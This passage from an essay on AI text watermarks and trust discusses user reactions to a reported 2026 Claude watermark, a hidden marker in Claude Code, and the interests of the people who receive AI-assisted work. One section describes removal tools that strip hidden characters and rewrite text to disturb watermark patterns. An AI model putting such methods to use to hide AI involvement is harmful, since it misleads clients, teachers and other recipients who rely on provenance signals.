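Readers who see an AI label may also assume that AI did more than it did. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Altay and Gilardi ran two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. They did so because they assumed AI had written the whole headline. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false.

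Claude's watermark can lead to the same mistake, because it doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. But participants in these experiments saw the label or disclosure immediately, whereas a watermark affects a reader's opinion only if someone with a detector checks the text. The results may also apply less to an agent's actions than to its writing. A maintainer can test a bug fix and may not care who wrote it if it passes.

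### The reaction to Claude's watermark

In August 2026, Anthropic announced a text watermark for Claude. ChatGPT did not yet have one, so this was roughly the situation that OpenAI had asked about. Within a week, dozens of people had posted on X that they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions because of the watermark. Business Insider interviewed four of them. According to Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026), some feared trouble with clients, employers or institutions that restrict AI-generated work.

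One of the four was Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy and was paying at least $100 a month for Claude. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interviews, reports that he used Claude mainly for coding but also for research and revising text. He worried that a watermark might remain in his own work even if Claude had only translated it, checked its spelling or corrected its citations. He was moving to Cursor and Grok.

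Two days after he cancelled, Anthropic published its explanation. It should have reassured him about the spelling, since a detector can find little in a few corrections, but not about the translation.

Others objected to the effect on the writing itself. The technology writer Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, argued that a tool should not give up any clarity or meaning to plant clues about a text's origin. He also complained that Anthropic promised on its help page to explain how Claude marks text but did not describe the method. Because Anthropic said there that the watermark was imperceptible and left the meaning unchanged, he had guessed that it used invisible characters. When he learned that it worked through the choice of words, he called himself "a fool who took Anthropic at its word". Anthropic had disclosed the watermark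 but still lost some trust because its description was vague.

Developers responded with removal tools. *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the most popular one, which the Paris entrepreneur Guillaume Meyer released within days, after spending about five hours on the first version. It strips out hidden characters and metadata, then rewrites the text to disturb the pattern of word choices, though it is not guaranteed to work. By 19 August it had more than 14,000 stars on GitHub. Users give stars to bookmark projects or show approval, so the count indicates interest but doesn't measure how many people used the tool.

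Meyer told Business Insider, "I am all for content attribution," but he objected that the watermark marks a text the same way whether Claude wrote it or only helped edit it. A more detailed label might satisfy him, but it wouldn't help someone who wants to hide AI use from a client.

### Did people stop using Claude?

Ubergizmo's *Claude AI Faces Wave Of Cancellations Over New Invisible Watermark Feature* (2026) reported a "noticeable wave" of cancellations, and the headline of TechRadar's *‘I think that Claude is about to start hemorrhaging customers'* quoted a prediction of much larger losses. The only data come from Anthropic, which told Business Insider that cancellations had not increased since the announcement. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* cautions that people regularly claim on X to be cancelling AI subscriptions. Some people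 who complained about the watermark also cited an unrelated news story about the family of Anthropic's chief executive.

Total cancellations could look stable even if a watermark drove some users away. Suppose a service has two million subscribers, and 80,000 of them cancel in an ordinary month. Another 1,000 cancellations over a watermark would raise the total by only about 1%, which would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. The total also leaves out people who kept paying but took their sensitive work elsewhere. Anthropic also made its statement in the first week, when many subscribers may not have heard the news.

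Even so, there is no sign of a reaction as large as OpenAI's survey might have suggested. Using a product less is a smaller step than cancelling it, and Claude's users may differ from ChatGPT's. People also tend to threaten to leave more often than they actually leave, especially when leaving means learning a new tool.

Some of the people who cancelled may never have received watermarked text. Press reports said the marking began on 2 August, but on 14 August Anthropic still wrote that "future Claude models" would have the watermark and that it was working on the older ones. These users were reacting to an announcement, and a company that added the same watermark without announcing it would have avoided their reaction until someone found out.

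### What people thought the watermark did

Several headlines could have led readers to think the watermark tracks people. Android Authority's *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (2026) warned in its full headline that the mark would "follow you around". The article explains that the mark stays in the text when someone copies it, but a reader who saw only the headline might think the mark reports where the user goes.

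The TechRadar article *ChatGPT's answers could soon contain invisible watermarks* is about a watermark that OpenAI had openly discussed, but a version of its headline described ChatGPT as "secretly" watermarking its answers. That headline confused a mark that people can't see with one they don't know about.

It is unclear how many people saw or believed Anthropic's statement that nobody can trace the watermark to a user. Six weeks earlier, developers had caught the company hiding information in punctuation, so some suspicion was reasonable. A survey that asked only whether people minded "watermarks" would therefore combine answers from people who understood the mark and people who thought it contained their name.

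### Comparing the marker and the watermark

Anthropic's two marks of 2026 come close to a natural experiment, because the same company hid one and announced the other:

| | Claude Code's punctuation marker | Claude's text watermark |
|---|---|---|
| How users learned of it | Developers found it after 89 days | Anthropic announced it |
| Who was affected | Some users with a custom server address | Nearly everyone who uses newer Claude models |
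| Payload | Clues about routing and time zone | Claude was probably involved |
| Reason | To catch resellers and copying | To comply with EU law |
| Main complaint | Anthropic hid it | Unfair exposure, or worse writing |
| Response | Anthropic removed it | Users posted about cancelling, developers built removal tools |
| Published effect on use | None, apart from Alibaba's ban | Anthropic saw no rise in cancellations |

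Some people object to disclosed marks as well as hidden ones, but for different reasons. Thereallo, one of the developers who found the marker, accepted Anthropic's aim but objected to the concealment. In August, users knew about the watermark and objected to what it might do to their work.

The larger number of complaints in August does not show that disclosure is worse for trust, because the watermark affected far more people, including writers and students as well as programmers. The people the marker affected may not have known about it, and some were in countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude, which gave them little standing to complain.

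Legal compulsion could have either raised or lowered users' trust. It gave Anthropic a respectable reason for the watermark in Europe, but users elsewhere could see that Anthropic had chosen to apply it to them. One user quoted by Gizmodo asked why someone who was not an EU citizen should get marked text from a paid subscription.

Trust in the company was also low for other reasons. In April, users had cancelled over problems with Claude Code's performance, and some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response, as Fortune (2026) reported. The marker was discovered in June. The anger in August may have been partly about these earlier events.

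CREATe, a British research centre on copyright, finds it strange that Google did something very similar years earlier without the same backlash. The method cannot be the reason, because Anthropic uses a version of Google's. Google's users may have trusted the company more, had less professional work at stake, or simply not noticed.

Google DeepMind's test on live Gemini conversations doesn't show how watermarks affect users' trust either, because people rated the answers, not whether they minded the watermark.

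A proper experiment would compare three groups of volunteers. One would use an unmarked agent, and the other two would use the same marked agent, with one group told about the mark before starting and the other learning of it later from a news report. Comparing the first two groups would show how much people mind being marked, and comparing the last two would show how much they mind not being told. If 5% of people normally stopped using the agent, the researchers would need about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 7%. An AI company could easily recruit that many, but none seems to have published such a test.

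### Trust that depends on not knowing

Between 2 April and 30 June, the marker did no visible damage to trust in Claude Code because hardly anyone knew about it. Subscription numbers may not reveal the harm a secret mark does until someone finds it. During those months, users were relying on a false understanding of the software. Their trust was well placed only if they would still have trusted the company after learning what it was doing.

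A company that cares only about keeping customers might prefer to keep a mark secret. Suppose 3% of users would leave if the company announced the mark, and 10% would leave if an outsider exposed it. The company would then expect to lose fewer users by keeping quiet if the chance of exposure was below 30%. Exposure is likely if the mark is in code on the user's own computer, but it may be very unlikely if the mark is a well-designed watermark added on the company's servers. The company therefore has the strongest commercial reason to hide a mark where users are least able to check for one.

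The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust* (2002), that societies should worry less about how much people trust and more about whether they trust the right people. She also thought that deception damages trust more than secrecy does. Keeping the key to Anthropic's watermark secret still leaves users with a true belief about what is in their text. The company's marker was closer to deception, because a sentence that seemed only to give the date also carried a message about the user.

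Disclosure can lower users' trust while making it better founded. A whistleblower who stops using an agent after learning that its text contains account numbers is right to leave, even though the company loses a customer. If she leaves because a headline wrongly suggests tracking, her distrust is misplaced, and a clearer explanation or an independent audit might bring her back.

### People who receive an agent's work

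User surveys leave out the people who receive what an agent sends. An agent can email hundreds of people or submit code to many projects for one user, and the recipients also need to decide what to trust. The public's four-to-one support for a detection tool suggests that many of them would welcome help. *Claude's hidden AI watermark*, a blog post by the software vendor Revolgy, says editors, teachers and hiring managers had spent three years asking for a reliable way to identify AI writing.

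Users' interests sometimes conflict with those of the people who receive their work. Gizmodo notes that some people who cancelled Claude admitted they did not want clients or teachers to detect their AI use. A client who has paid for a person's work has a good claim to know that a machine did it. If a freelancer loses trust in Claude because the watermark could reveal this, that is a poor argument against the watermark, since she valued Claude's help in misleading the client.

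The claim is weaker against someone who wrote a report in Polish and had Claude translate it. If the recipient treats a positive result as proof that AI wrote the report, the watermark has made their judgement worse. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* welcomes marking but warns that it is risky unless people come to share an understanding of what AI use means. CREATe is more cautious and advises anyone whose reputation a Claude watermark would destroy to avoid using Claude even for part of a text.

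Recipients get little from a mark they can't read. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a note from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, suggests that a watermark could help a business verify a supplier's work. But a small business that suspects its supplier of passing off AI work may not have access to the detector.

Platforms are adopting other ways to identify AI writing. Axios reports that Substack has built in Pangram, a detector that looks for typical features of AI writing, and that LinkedIn is testing a button labelled "seems like AI slop". Both can lead to false accusations against people who write in a similar style without using AI. A positive watermark result would be better evidence, provided the detector had a low error rate and the recipient understood that "processed by Claude" can mean that Claude translated the text.
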